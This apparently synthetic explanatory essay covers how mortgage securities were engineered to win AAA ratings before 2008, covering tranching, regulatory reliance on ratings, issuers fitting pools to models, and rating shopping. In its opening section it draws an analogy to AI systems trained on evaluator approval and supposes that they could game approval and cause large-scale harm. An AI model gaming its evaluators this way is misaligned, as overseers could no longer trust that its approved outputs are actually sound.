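# Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis: how products built to win an evaluator's approval caused systemic harm

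## How mortgage pools earned a AAA grade, and why the grade mattered

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Private companies called rating agencies assign the grades, and three of them, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominated the American market in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. The top grade is AAA (Moody's writes it Aaa). Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's graded $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS), which are bonds that pay investors from a pool of home loans, and it gave Aaa to 90% of them by value. Many of the loans were subprime, meaning they were made to borrowers with a higher than usual risk of default. House prices began to fall nationally in 2006, defaults rose sharply, and from July 2007 the agencies cut their grades in bulk. The losses that followed played a large part in the crisis. These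 figures come from *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

Most of the lenders, banks and agencies involved wanted a passing grade, or the fee for giving one, which raises the question of whether many such parties can cause a disaster that none of them planned. When Phil Angelides (2010), the commission's chairman, opened its hearing on Moody's, he offered several possible reasons for the firm's errors: bad models, payment by the bankers whose securities it graded, a push for profit and market share, and poor management. None of these requires anyone to want a crisis. The same question now comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence, because developers train and select AI systems largely by whether human or automated judges approve of their output. If the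 ratings case is a fair guide, AI systems could cause large-scale harm without intending to.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one really wants, as a grade stands in for safety. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the goal once people base decisions on it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple formal version in which a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a measure M, and so admits whatever scores M ≥ c, where c is the pass mark. If M is G plus random error, the cases that pass will contain more than their share of lucky errors, even if nobody cheats. Blind selection is a process that keeps whatever passes the test and drops the rest, with nobody aiming at the harm that follows. Approval gaming is gaining an evaluator's approval by means that do not deliver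 what the approval should certify. A banker who rearranges a mortgage pool until it passes, without making it safer, is gaming approval, and may well regard the work as ordinary engineering. Scheming also requires knowingly deceiving an evaluator in pursuit of a hidden aim.

### From the borrower to the investor

A household borrows from a lender to buy a house. The lender sells the loan to an investment bank, which combines it with many others and places the pool in a separate legal entity called a special purpose vehicle. The vehicle issues bonds and uses the households' monthly payments to pay the bondholders. Before selling the bonds, the issuer (the bank or company that creates and sells a security) pays one or more rating agencies to grade them. Banks, insurers, pension funds and other investors then buy the bonds, largely because of those grades.

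Selling a mortgage could reduce or remove the lender's stake in whether the household repaid it. In *Credit Rating Agencies* (2021), a note that is very hard on the agencies, the law student Colin Bradshaw writes that a lender collected its fee on the day it made the loan and had no stake in repayment once it sold the loan. That is a little too strong as a general description. In the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001), four federal banking regulators described sellers who often kept the first losses on a pool themselves to reassure investors. A lender who did so still had something to lose, though often much less than one who kept the whole loan.

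The investors who bought these securities had the most money at risk but the least information about the loans, and many relied on the letter grade instead of examining the loans themselves. Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's whom the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff quote, acknowledged that investors generally could not get loan-by-loan data and that many could not have followed the statistical methods anyway. Repeating the agencies' analysis would also have meant paying for it twice.

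### How a pool of risky loans yields a safe bond

The issuer divides the claims on a pool into tranches, which are bonds ranked by the order in which they take losses. Money from the households goes first to the senior tranche, then to the next, and so on down. Losses reach the lowest tranche first and then move up. A tranche's credit support is the share of the pool that can be lost before that tranche loses anything.

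The commission's staff drew up a hypothetical RMBS to show typical proportions: 80% AAA bonds, 15% A and AA bonds, 3% BBB bonds, and 2% BB bonds and equity. The equity is a residual claim that takes the first losses and usually has no grade. The following figures are simple arithmetic from those sizes.

| Tranche | Share of pool | Credit support | Tranche's loss if the pool loses 4% | If it loses 10% | If it loses 25% |
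|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 80% | 20% | none | none | 6% |
| A and AA | 15% | 5% | none | 33% | all |
| BBB | 3% | 2% | 67% | all | all |
| BB and equity | 2% | none | all | all | all |

The AAA holders look very well protected here. If the sale of a repossessed house recovers half of what the borrower owed, 40% of the loans by value would have to default before the AAA bonds lost any money. But the BBB slice is so thin that it goes from untouched to worthless when pool losses rise from 2% to 5%. This became important when banks combined BBB slices from many pools into new securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs).

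Tranching determines who bears a mortgage pool's losses without changing their total. Investors accept the lowest interest rate on AAA bonds, so an issuer generally gains by making the AAA slice as large as the rating agencies allow. On a $1 billion pool, lowering the credit support for AAA from 20% to 15% turns $50 million of lower-grade bonds into AAA bonds without any change to the loans.

The amount of support needed depends on whether the loans default separately or together. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff explain this with two bonds. Each has a 50% chance of paying $1 and a 50% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. A vehicle holds both bonds and sells a senior claim and a junior claim, each for $1. The senior claim gets the first dollar, so it fails only if both bonds default.

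Suppose first that the defaults are perfectly correlated, so that either both bonds pay or neither does. The senior claim then fails with probability 0.5, so it is no safer than either bond. Now suppose that the defaults are independent. The senior claim fails only if both bonds fail, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, half the risk of each bond. The junior claim pays only if both bonds pay, so it fails with probability 0.75. Together the two claims still collect $1 on average, because packaging has only shifted risk from the senior claim to the junior one.

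Real cases lie between independence and perfect correlation. If ρ is the correlation between the two defaults and p the probability of each, the senior claim fails with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), which for these bonds is 0.25 + 0.25ρ. With two bonds, a modest error in ρ changes this probability only modestly, but the effect grows with the size of the pool. Suppose a pool has ten such bonds and the senior claim needs only one of them to pay. If defaults are independent, the claim fails with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand; if they are perfectly correlated, it still fails half the time. Mistaking perfect correlation for independence therefore understates the risk by a factor of two with two bonds and by a factor of about 500 with ten. The whole attraction of the business was large pools, where a wrong guess about correlation could also do the most harm. The staff name a fall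 in house prices as the obvious thing that could make many mortgages fail together.

### What AAA meant

Moody's bases its grades on expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the investment lost in a default. S&P and Fitch used the probability of default alone, but investors and regulators treated the scales as roughly equivalent. To earn a grade from Moody's, a tranche needed an expected loss below the benchmark for that grade. The five-year benchmark for Aaa was 0.0016%, or $16 on a $1 million bond. For Baa3, the lowest investment grade, it was 1.6775%, about a thousand times the Aaa figure. For Baa1, two grades above Baa3, it was 0.605%, or $6,050 on the same bond.

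If investors recover half their money in a default, an expected loss of 0.0016% corresponds to a default probability of about one in 31,000 over five years. Moody's gave Aaa to 42,625 RMBS tranches between 2000 and 2007, so its benchmark implied one or two defaults among all of them in their first five years. Nobody could distinguish a risk of one in 31,000 from a risk of one in 3,000 using a short track record, so the figure had to come from a model, and buyers had to trust whoever ran it.

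The older record of corporate bonds gave some reason for caution. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy cites W. Braddock Hickman's study of American bonds from 1900 to 1943, in which 10% of Moody's Aaa debt defaulted, compared with more than 40% of Ba debt. Those figures cover four decades, including the Great Depression, so they are not directly comparable with a five-year benchmark. Still, they suggest that the agencies ranked bonds by risk fairly well, but that the risk behind each grade could change a great deal from one period to another. A capital rule or an investment limit that treats AAA debt as nearly riskless is sound only if the debt actually carries that little risk.

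A casual reader might not have realized that the grade concerned default, not the price an investor could get by selling early. Partnoy notes that in 1994 S&P began adding a small "r" to some ratings, including some AAA ratings, to warn of risks other than credit risk.

### How an opinion became a legal pass mark

John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, for railroad bonds. His firm and the rivals that followed sold investors manuals of their ratings. In *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*, the economist Lawrence White calls this the "investor pays" model and observes that it met a need when companies did not have to publish standardised accounts. A publisher whose ratings misled people could expect to sell fewer manuals.

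Regulators began using ratings in bank rules in the 1930s, after thousands of banks had failed. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, ruled that banks could carry publicly traded bonds in their books at cost if the bonds were graded BBB or better, but had to write down the others. In February 1936 the Comptroller barred banks from buying bonds that the "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. By Partnoy's account, more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 listed bond issues failed this test. Bankers protested that the rule favoured large companies and would lull banks into thinking a bond safe because of its grade. The Comptroller, J.F.T. O'Connor, replied in a speech that May that bank directors remained responsible for their investments and that his office did not mean to hand the job of judging them to the rating services. In White's view, the regulators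 had done so by giving private opinions the force of law.

The 1936 rule also gave issuers that hoped to sell to banks good reason to get their bonds graded before the sale. Until then, the agencies had graded bonds after issue. This less obvious effect of the rule matters more for mortgages, because an issuer that learns the grade before the sale can still change the product. A bank assembling a mortgage pool could change the loans or the tranche sizes in an afternoon, whereas a railroad could do little to its tracks and debts to get a better grade from Moody's.

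State insurance regulators followed from 1951, requiring insurers to hold more capital against lower-rated bonds. In the early 1970s, the big agencies stopped charging investors and began charging issuers. Nobody has settled why, but White mentions the photocopier, which let investors share one manual among friends, and the 1970 bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad, which frightened bond buyers and made issuers willing to pay for a rating. The "issuer pays" model creates an obvious conflict of interest, and many people blame the crisis on it. White replies that the model had been in use for more than thirty years before the crisis. That is a fair objection to treating the conflict as a complete explanation, but it is weaker evidence that the conflict was harmless once issuers had a product they could redesign at will.

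The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, tied its own rules to ratings in 1975. (Partnoy dates the change to 1973, when the SEC first proposed it.) The SEC wanted brokers to hold capital in line with the risk of their bonds, and used ratings to measure that risk. It saw that a bogus agency might sell AAA grades to any company that paid enough, and that a broker might claim such a grade was a recognised one. So it created a category of approved agency, the "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", and put Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. This kept out bogus agencies by limiting whose grades counted, but it did not involve checking whether the grades were any good. The SEC never defined the criteria for entry and admitted only four more firms in the next 25 years. By the end of 2000, mergers had left only the original three.

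Other rules also came to depend on the same agencies' ratings, and several directly concerned mortgages. A 1984 law let federally chartered institutions invest in mortgage securities that had one of the two highest grades. In 1989 the government relaxed a rule on pension funds so that they could buy asset-backed securities rated A or higher, including RMBS. That same year, Congress barred savings associations from holding corporate bonds rated below investment grade.

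The limits on money-market funds, which people use much like bank accounts, are the best test of what such a rule does to a market. These funds could buy only short-term debt in the top two rating categories, or unrated debt of comparable quality. In 1991 the SEC also capped their holdings in the second category at 5% of a fund's assets. Partnoy draws on a 1992 Federal Reserve paper by Leland Crabbe and Mitchell Post, who found that the funds' holdings of second-category commercial paper (short-term company debt) fell from $24.7 billion in the second half of 1989 to $23 million at the end of 1991. The extra interest that second-category companies paid rose from 0.21 to 0.47 percentage points between June 1990 and February 1991. The funds cut these holdings to almost nothing, although the rule allowed 5%, partly out of fear. Several issuers of commercial paper had defaulted in 1989 and 1990,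 and holdings had already dropped to $13.8 billion in the first half of 1990, before the SEC published its proposal that July. After allowing for the defaults and the recession, Crabbe and Post still conclude that the rule significantly cut the supply of credit to medium-grade companies.

The rule that most directly affected mortgage tranches came in November 2001, when American bank regulators set new capital requirements for securitisations. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer any. The old rules did not distinguish well between senior and junior tranches of the same pool, which carry very different risks. Regulators addressed this by "using credit ratings from rating agencies to measure the level of risk", as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told bank chief executives in its bulletin *Risk-Based Capital* (2001).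 According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff, banks now needed five times as much capital for a BBB security as for a AAA or AA one, and ten times as much for a BB security.

At the standard capital charge of 8% for BBB bonds, a bank with $8 million of spare capital could hold $100 million of them or $500 million of AAA bonds. This was sensible regulation if the AAA rating was right, but if it was wrong, the bank had five times the exposure with no more capital to absorb the losses. The bank saved capital as soon as a bond was rated AAA, and would learn only years later whether the rating was right. The rule put Manheim and Garrabrant's pass mark c into law almost exactly, with a large reward for meeting it.

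### Partnoy's "regulatory license"

Partnoy described the general problem in 1999, two years before the capital rule and eight years before the mass downgrades. The agencies had been slow to see a string of defaults in the 1990s, and market prices often moved before their grades did, yet they were more prosperous than ever. This puzzled Partnoy because the usual theory was that an agency depends on its reputation and so does not dare mislead. He argued that by then the agencies were mostly selling what he called a regulatory license, the power of a private firm, in place of the regulator, to decide how a legal rule applies.

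He used meat grading as an analogy. Customers would pay a firm to grade meat because its grades were accurate, and would stop paying if it passed bad meat. But if the Department of Agriculture ruled that people could buy only Grade A meat, and that only a few approved firms could award the grade, buyers would need the stamp whether or not they believed it. A firm could then pass meat full of fat and filler, and would lose its business only if the department removed it from the list. The rule would also affect the price of a grade. With free entry, competition pushes that price down to the cost of producing the grade. A single approved grader can charge up to the full benefit that buyers get from the stamp, and the rule raises that benefit by making the stamp a condition of buying.

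In *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy*, submitted to an SEC roundtable after the crash, Partnoy (2009) compared ratings to a driver's licence and concluded that agencies could issue poor grades and issuers would still have to buy them. Thomas McGuire, an executive vice president at Moody's, had made part of this criticism in 1995, when he told an SEC audience that the regulatory use of ratings was a "chronic sickness" in his industry.

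The theory accounts well for buyers who wanted the letters even when they doubted the bonds, and the money-market episode supports it. It does not show that the grades were empty, and Hickman's figures suggest that they contained real information about relative risk. Regulation was also not the only source of demand. Many investors relied on ratings because they could not see the loans. Private contracts also used ratings. In a 2004 survey that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff cite, 87% of responding organisations with outstanding debt had been obliged to maintain a particular rating. White, who otherwise agrees with much of Partnoy's history, notes that a few small agencies without SEC recognition survived by selling research to investors, so some buyers were evidently still willing to pay for information alone. The safest reading is that regulation reduced the penalty agencies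 faced for unreliable grades but did not eliminate it.

The courts might also have penalised the agencies, but the agencies had strong legal defences. Accountants and other experts can be held liable for misstatements in the documents that accompany a new security, but SEC Rule 436(g) exempted the recognised agencies. Moody's and S&P also argued, with some success, that they were publishers and that the First Amendment protected their grades as opinions, as it protects the press. S&P printed a disclaimer that users "should not rely on any credit rating" when making an investment decision. In *Quinn v. McGraw-Hill*, a case against S&P's owner, a federal appeals court held in 1999 that an investor's reliance on a rating had not been reasonable, even though savings associations at the time could not lawfully buy a corporate bond without an investment-grade rating.

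In 2006, Congress passed its first law to oversee the recognised agencies. The law took effect in June 2007, a few weeks before the mass downgrades began, and it barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

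## 2000 to 2006: mortgages and deals built to pass the rating models

Congress left the agencies to choose their own rating methods, which were largely statistical models. An analyst entered the details of every loan in a pool, and the model calculated how much credit support each grade required. An issuer that knew roughly how the model worked could choose the grade it wanted and then design a pool and a set of tranches to earn it.

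### How Moody's graded a pool

From about 1996 until the end of 2006, Moody's graded subprime pools by a method that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff reconstructed from the firm's public documents. Moody's first estimated the mean pool loss, the share of the original loan balance that the pool was expected to lose over its life. Its formulas linked a loan's features to the chance of default and to the share of the loan lost in a default. A higher loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the house's value) raised both, while a higher credit score lowered the chance of default. The estimate also depended on debt relative to income, an adjustable interest rate, missing proof of income and the outlook for the local housing market. Moody's then multiplied the estimate by an "originator factor", which was below one for lenders it trusted and above one for lenders it did not.

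A pool with a mean loss of 4% might lose 2% or 12%, so the next step was to estimate the spread of possible losses. Moody's assumed a standard deviation, smaller for pools with many loans in many states, and used it with the mean to draw a lognormal curve, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail of rare, very large losses. The standard deviation largely determined the probability assigned to those large losses, so it had to reflect any risk that falling house prices would make loans default together.

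Moody's could then calculate each tranche's expected loss. If a pool loses $3 million and a tranche has credit support of $1 million, the remaining $2 million is unsupported. For the most senior tranche, with pool loss L and credit support CS, the sum is:

expected loss = Σ (L − CS) × P(L), over every outcome in which L is greater than CS

A lower tranche works the same way, except that its losses cannot exceed its size. Moody's calculated how much the expected loss would reduce the bond's yield, then compared that reduction with a standard schedule to find the grade. A committee of analysts and managers could adjust the result before voting on it.

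In 2003 Moody's adopted a newer model, Moody's Mortgage Metrics or M3, for two other kinds of mortgage: large loans to borrowers with good credit, and "Alt-A" loans, which ranked between prime and subprime and often required little proof of income. M3 ran every loan through 1,250 economic scenarios, each with its own path for interest rates, state unemployment and state house prices, and used the results to estimate the distribution of losses. Across the scenarios, house prices rose by about 4% a year on average. At that rate a $200,000 house is worth about $243,000 after five years, and an owner who can no longer pay the mortgage can usually sell or refinance. Moody's phased in a subprime version of M3 only in late 2006, so this assumption, which many people have since cited, cannot explain most of the subprime ratings of the boom.

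Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings from 1995 to 2005, described the data behind its model, LEVELS, in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the record of a Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations hearing on the agencies. The 1996 version drew on about 250,000 loans, and a version from late 2002 or early 2003 on about 650,000. His analysts then collected data on 2.8 million loans for the next version. By early 2004, the first results indicated that some subprime and Alt-A loans were riskier than S&P had assumed in its current model. S&P adjusted that model in March 2005 but, to Raiter's knowledge, never used the version built on the full data. He blamed a shortage of staff and computing resources, though internal emails also mention market share. In July 2006, S&P made a major revision that required 40% more credit support for BBB subprime bonds.

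### Fitting a pool to the model

A 1996 Moody's document showed how changes in the features of two hypothetical loan pools affected their mean loss. Raising the average loan-to-value ratio by ten percentage points increased the mean loss from 0.82% to 1.39% in one pool and from 2.96% to 4.76% in the other. With figures like these, a banker could estimate how much credit support a feature would require before sending Moody's anything.

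To get a rating, the issuer sent the agency a data file with the details of each loan. By 2003 a typical file covered about a thousand loans, with at least 85 data points for each. If the agency required more credit support than the issuer wanted, the issuer could replace the loans that raised the requirement most, or move the tranche boundaries slightly, and try again. The most profitable pool would usually be one that only just qualified for the ratings the issuer wanted.

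Moody's expected the managers of some CDOs to run its model on the bonds they actually bought. For RMBS, it is harder to establish how closely issuers could reproduce the agencies' calculations. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) mentions a press report that the New York Attorney General was investigating eight large issuers over allegations that they had reverse engineered rating models, sometimes with the help of former agency employees. But an issuer hardly needed the exact model. Ashcraft and colleagues built a deliberately simple default model from variables on the agencies' published lists, and its predictions tracked actual defaults quite closely until the last years of the boom.

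Buyers also paid more for bonds with better ratings. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) compared subprime bonds after adjusting for the features of the loans and the securities. The remaining differences in rating were closely tied to price but were much less useful for predicting default. If these preliminary findings are right, buyers paid more for a better rating than its information about the bond justified.

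### A pool that gets worse and keeps its grade

Suppose, for illustration, that a $1 billion pool has a mean loss of 4% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. For simplicity, this example compares the senior tranche's expected loss directly with Moody's five-year Aaa benchmark of 0.0016%. The tranche passes with 17% credit support, which gives an expected loss of 0.0014%, but would fail with 16%, which gives 0.0021%. So the issuer chooses 17% and sells $830 million of Aaa bonds.

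Now the lender that supplies the loans stops interviewing applicants, and no longer rejects loans when the applicant's job looks insecure or the house's valuation looks inflated. The next pool has the same credit scores, loan-to-value ratios on paper, documents and mix of states, so the model produces the same result. But suppose the true mean loss is now 6%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

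| | According to the model | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pool loss | 4% | 6% |
| Chance that a tranche with 10% credit support loses money | 1.5% | 9.4% |
| Chance that the senior tranche loses money | about 1 in 2,100 | about 1 in 140 |
| Expected loss on the senior tranche | 0.0014% | 0.027% |
| Credit support needed for Aaa | 17% | 27% |

The expected loss on the senior tranche has risen about nineteenfold, though it is still small, at about $270 on every $1 million. The tranche's real risk warrants a rating of Aa2, two grades lower. The pool can support only $730 million of Aaa bonds, so the other $100 million is rated too high. The chance of loss on the lower tranche has risen from remote to nearly one in ten. Nobody has falsified any data. The lender has saved the cost of the interviews and has more loans to sell.

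Moody's could have caught this through its originator factor if it had noticed that the lender had changed its habits. Otherwise, the first sign would have been the defaults, and by then the lender might have sold several more pools.

### Why the default models failed

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that subprime lenders who sold their loans had little reason to collect soft information, which a buyer cannot verify. A lender can document and pass on hard information, such as a credit score. A loan officer's sense that an applicant may soon lose a job is soft, and interviewing applicants to acquire it costs money. A lender who keeps the loan recovers that cost by avoiding bad borrowers, but one who sells it does not, because the buyer will pay the same for loans to two borrowers with the same score. Buyers may realise this and pay less for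 all such loans, but the lower price still gives the lender no reason to interview applicants.

The share of new subprime loans that lenders sold into securities grew from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. If lenders were using less soft information, their interest rates should have depended more on hard information, and they did. The borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio together explained about 3% of the variation in rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, especially a low score, where a loan officer's judgement should matter most. This counts against the rival explanation that cheap money simply led lenders to accept riskier customers, because lenders who could still tell which customers were riskier should have charged them more.

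Rajan, Seru and Vig then built a default model of the general kind that S&P used, fitted it to loans from 1997 to 2000, and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. The model predicted that about 6% of loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. House prices were still rising over those two years, so the crash does not explain the error.

The crash does affect the errors for 2005 and 2006 loans, and Rajan and colleagues tried to remove its effect. They first refitted the model with all the data through the year before the loans were made. They then also gave it each state's future change in house prices, which no forecaster could have known. The errors, in percentage points of loans, were as follows.

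| Loans made in | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted each year | Refitted, with future house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

So even a modeller who knew exactly how house prices would change would have underestimated defaults. The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios and, from 2003, for loans with little or no documentation. For defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before most lenders were selling most of their loans, the same approach had an average error close to zero. S&P seems to have reached a similar view belatedly. In November 2007 it raised LEVELS' default predictions for loans without documentation by about 60%.

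Nobody can observe the soft information that lenders stopped collecting, so the study had to infer the change from interest rates and defaults across the whole market, without knowing how much each lender sold. Default models have also failed in periods with almost no private securitisation, so lender incentives are not the only thing that can make them fail. Still, the pattern of the errors is hard to explain by bad luck with house prices alone.

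Economists call this kind of failure a Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that a relationship estimated from past behaviour may not hold once a policy changes people's incentives. It goes beyond the lucky errors in the simplest form of Goodhart's law, because the error in the measure grew as lenders responded to what buyers were measuring. More data would have helped S&P only to a limited extent, since lenders had been more careful when they made the old loans.

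### The dispute over a credit score of 620

Much besides securitisation changed between 1997 and 2006. To isolate its effect, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, compared borrowers just above and just below a FICO score of 620, who were almost identical but whose loans were not equally easy to sell. FICO is the standard American credit score; nearly all borrowers score between 500 and 800, and a higher score indicates a safer borrower.

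The number of mortgages jumped at a credit score of 620, so a borrower with 621 was much more likely to have one than a borrower with 619. The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* traces the use of this cutoff to the 1990s, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, released research linking about half of all defaults to scores below 620. Loans just above 620 defaulted more than loans just below it, although borrowers with higher scores should ordinarily be slightly safer. Keys and colleagues favour the explanation that investors were more willing to buy loans just above 620, so lenders took less care over them. After testing other explanations, they concluded that securitisation had weakened subprime lenders' incentive to screen borrowers.

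Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and moral hazard*, accept that lenders behaved differently at a credit score of 620 but dispute that securitisation was the reason. They trace the cutoff to guidelines written for lenders rather than for the firms that securitise loans. If lenders follow a guideline to screen applicants below 620 more closely, the borrowers they approve just below the line will default less than those just above it, whether or not anyone sells the loans. If securitisation were the cause, the share of loans sold should also jump at 620. In Bubb and Kaufman's main sample, of loans that Fannie and Freddie were allowed to buy, the default rate jumped but the share sold did not. Keys and colleagues replied that this evidence pooled loans sold to private issuers with loans sold to Fannie and Freddie, and that the 620 rule applied only to low-documentation loans.

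The claim has since narrowed. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) used data on both loans that banks kept and loans they sold. It reports an effect on low-documentation subprime loans that worked through how often and how quickly lenders sold them, and that affected features investors did not see. This fits the pattern in the default models, but Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig co-wrote all three studies, so it is not quite independent confirmation. Taken alone, the jump at 620 is weak evidence that selling loans made lenders careless. On either theory, though, a point or two on a credit score changed how closely a lender examined an applicant.

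Relying so heavily on the FICO score was also a problem because it estimates the chance that a borrower will have trouble repaying only over the next two years. An older study that Rajan and colleagues cite found that the score's power to predict mortgage defaults fell by about a quarter over three to five years. The score also leaves out the borrower's income and assets.

### Worse loans behind the same credit support

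Agencies could have offset any increase in loan risk by demanding more credit support. Ashcraft and colleagues tested whether they did, using 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals from 2001 to 2007, which contained 12.1 million loans and made up nearly 90% of the market. For each half-year, they fitted their default model only to data available to the agencies at the time, and predicted a default rate for every new deal. They then compared the credit support behind each deal's AAA bonds with its predicted default rate, allowing for insurance, spare interest income and the geographical spread of the loans.

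From 2001 to the end of 2004 the agencies became stricter, even after adjusting for risk. Then they became more lenient. Between the start of 2005 and the middle of 2007, risk-adjusted credit support fell by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals. Unadjusted credit support for subprime deals hardly changed, so issuers were getting roughly the same share of AAA bonds as before from visibly riskier pools.

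About half of the adjusted decline came from slowing house prices, which raised the defaults predicted by the model. The decline remains when Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery hold price growth fixed, and the agencies' own models used recent price trends. Both facts weaken the defense that the agencies meant to look past short-term swings in prices. The agencies may instead have been reacting late to the low early defaults on loans from 2003 to 2005. The figures cannot show whether the cause was an honest lag of that kind or a wish to keep business during the busiest years.

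The ratings still contained information, since deals with more credit support generally had worse loans. But deals full of low-documentation loans performed worse than their credit support implied, even compared with deals that were risky in other ways, and this was true of every year's deals from 2001 onwards. The agencies required more credit support when documents were missing, but apparently not enough, in the part of the market where buyers depended most on how careful the lender had been.

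### What issuers designed and what lenders drifted into

Someone had to choose the tranche sizes in every deal, and choosing loans with the grade in mind was also deliberate, at least in part. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, said its documents showed bankers substituting worse assets at the last minute. A banker who did that after seeing the likely grade was plainly gaming approval. A wide range of conduct lies between that and setting credit support at the level an agency had asked for, as any issuer would.

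The change among lenders needed much less design. It came about by blind selection, with investors' purchases as the test. A lender could notice which loans sold easily and make more of them without knowing what LEVELS was, and a loan officer told to skip an interview may have thought only of the time saved. The average credit score of securitised subprime borrowers, the number that buyers looked at first, rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, while the share of loans with little or no documentation rose from about 25% to about 45%. A later version of *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, by Seru, Rajan and Vig, describes an incentive to make loans that rate highly on the features reported to investors, even where unreported features point to a worse borrower. A lender could follow that incentive on purpose or by copying what its competitors were selling, and the model would treat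 the resulting pool the same way.

Some people at the rating agencies also gradually relaxed their standards. Eric Kolchinsky, who was in charge of rating subprime-backed CDOs at Moody's for most of 2007, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he did not believe managers had lowered standards deliberately. He said the loans seemed to perform so well during the boom that it was easy to justify changing methods, and even easier to avoid asking whether lending standards had declined.

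## 2004 to 2007: how competition favoured the lenient rater

Published grades can become too generous even if every agency is unbiased and none changes its standards, because issuers choose which agencies to hire. Rating shopping means asking several agencies for a grade and using the most favourable. Suppose a pool deserves to fail, and each agency's estimate of its quality is the truth plus a normally distributed random error that is as likely to be harsh as generous. The pool passes only if the error is in its favour and larger than one standard deviation. One agency will pass it 16% of the time. If the issuer tries three agencies with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8413³, or about 40%.

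Requiring two grades helps a good deal. Two agencies named in advance would both wrongly pass the pool only 2.5% of the time. If the issuer can pick any two of the three, the chance rises to 6.8%, more than two and a half times as high.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang explain in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013) that a bank that disliked a preliminary grade could pay a small fee to break the contract, keep the grade secret and go to another agency. Buyers saw only the approvals, so they could not tell when other agencies had turned a deal down. Kolchinsky told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that while he ran subprime CDO ratings at Moody's, he could refuse only one especially questionable deal. The banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA grades he wanted.

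### Why complexity and booms made it worse

White objected to blaming the "issuer pays" model because issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s without a disaster on this scale. In 2009, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp suggested that the growing complexity of assets could explain why issuers began shopping for ratings only after decades of paying for them. In their model, agencies make unbiased forecasts and issuers can choose among them. Agencies will reach much the same view of a simple bond, so the issuer has little to gain from seeking a second rating. They will disagree more about a complex asset, so the most generous rating will be further from the truth.

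The earlier example shows the effect if the agencies' errors grow while the shortfall, meaning how far the pool's true quality is below the pass mark, stays the same.

| Standard deviation of each agency's error | One agency passes the pool | At least one of three does | Two named in advance both do | At least two of three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the shortfall | 2.3% | 6.7% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
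| Equal to the shortfall | 16% | 40% | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| Twice the shortfall | 31% | 67% | 9.5% | 23% |

An issuer that can try three agencies instead of one raises its chance of a pass by 4 percentage points in the first row, 25 in the second and 36 in the third. These gains depend on the agencies making different mistakes. If all three underestimate the risk of a national fall in house prices, they will all pass the pool and the issuer has no need to shop. Shopping can therefore explain why some deals got better grades than they deserved, but it is a poor explanation for an error that every agency shared.

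An agency can also loosen its own standard to win or keep business, a practice called rating catering. *The Credit Ratings Game*, by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models an agency that weighs the fee for a generous grade against the damage to its reputation if the bond defaults. Grades are more likely to be inflated when many investors take them on trust, and during booms, when the agency has less reason to worry about its reputation. In the model, competition makes catering easier rather than improving the ratings, because the agency's customer is the issuer, who wants a higher grade.

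If agencies keep to their standards and issuers merely shop for the highest rating, regulators could let investors correct for this by requiring every request for a rating to be published. Disclosure would help much less if the agencies themselves are lowering their standards.

### Testing shopping against catering

A bond with two AAA ratings should perform better than a bond with one if agencies hold to their standards, because it has met both agencies' standards, while a second agency may have turned down the other bond. If agencies loosen their standards to please issuers, a second AAA adds little information about how the bond will perform.

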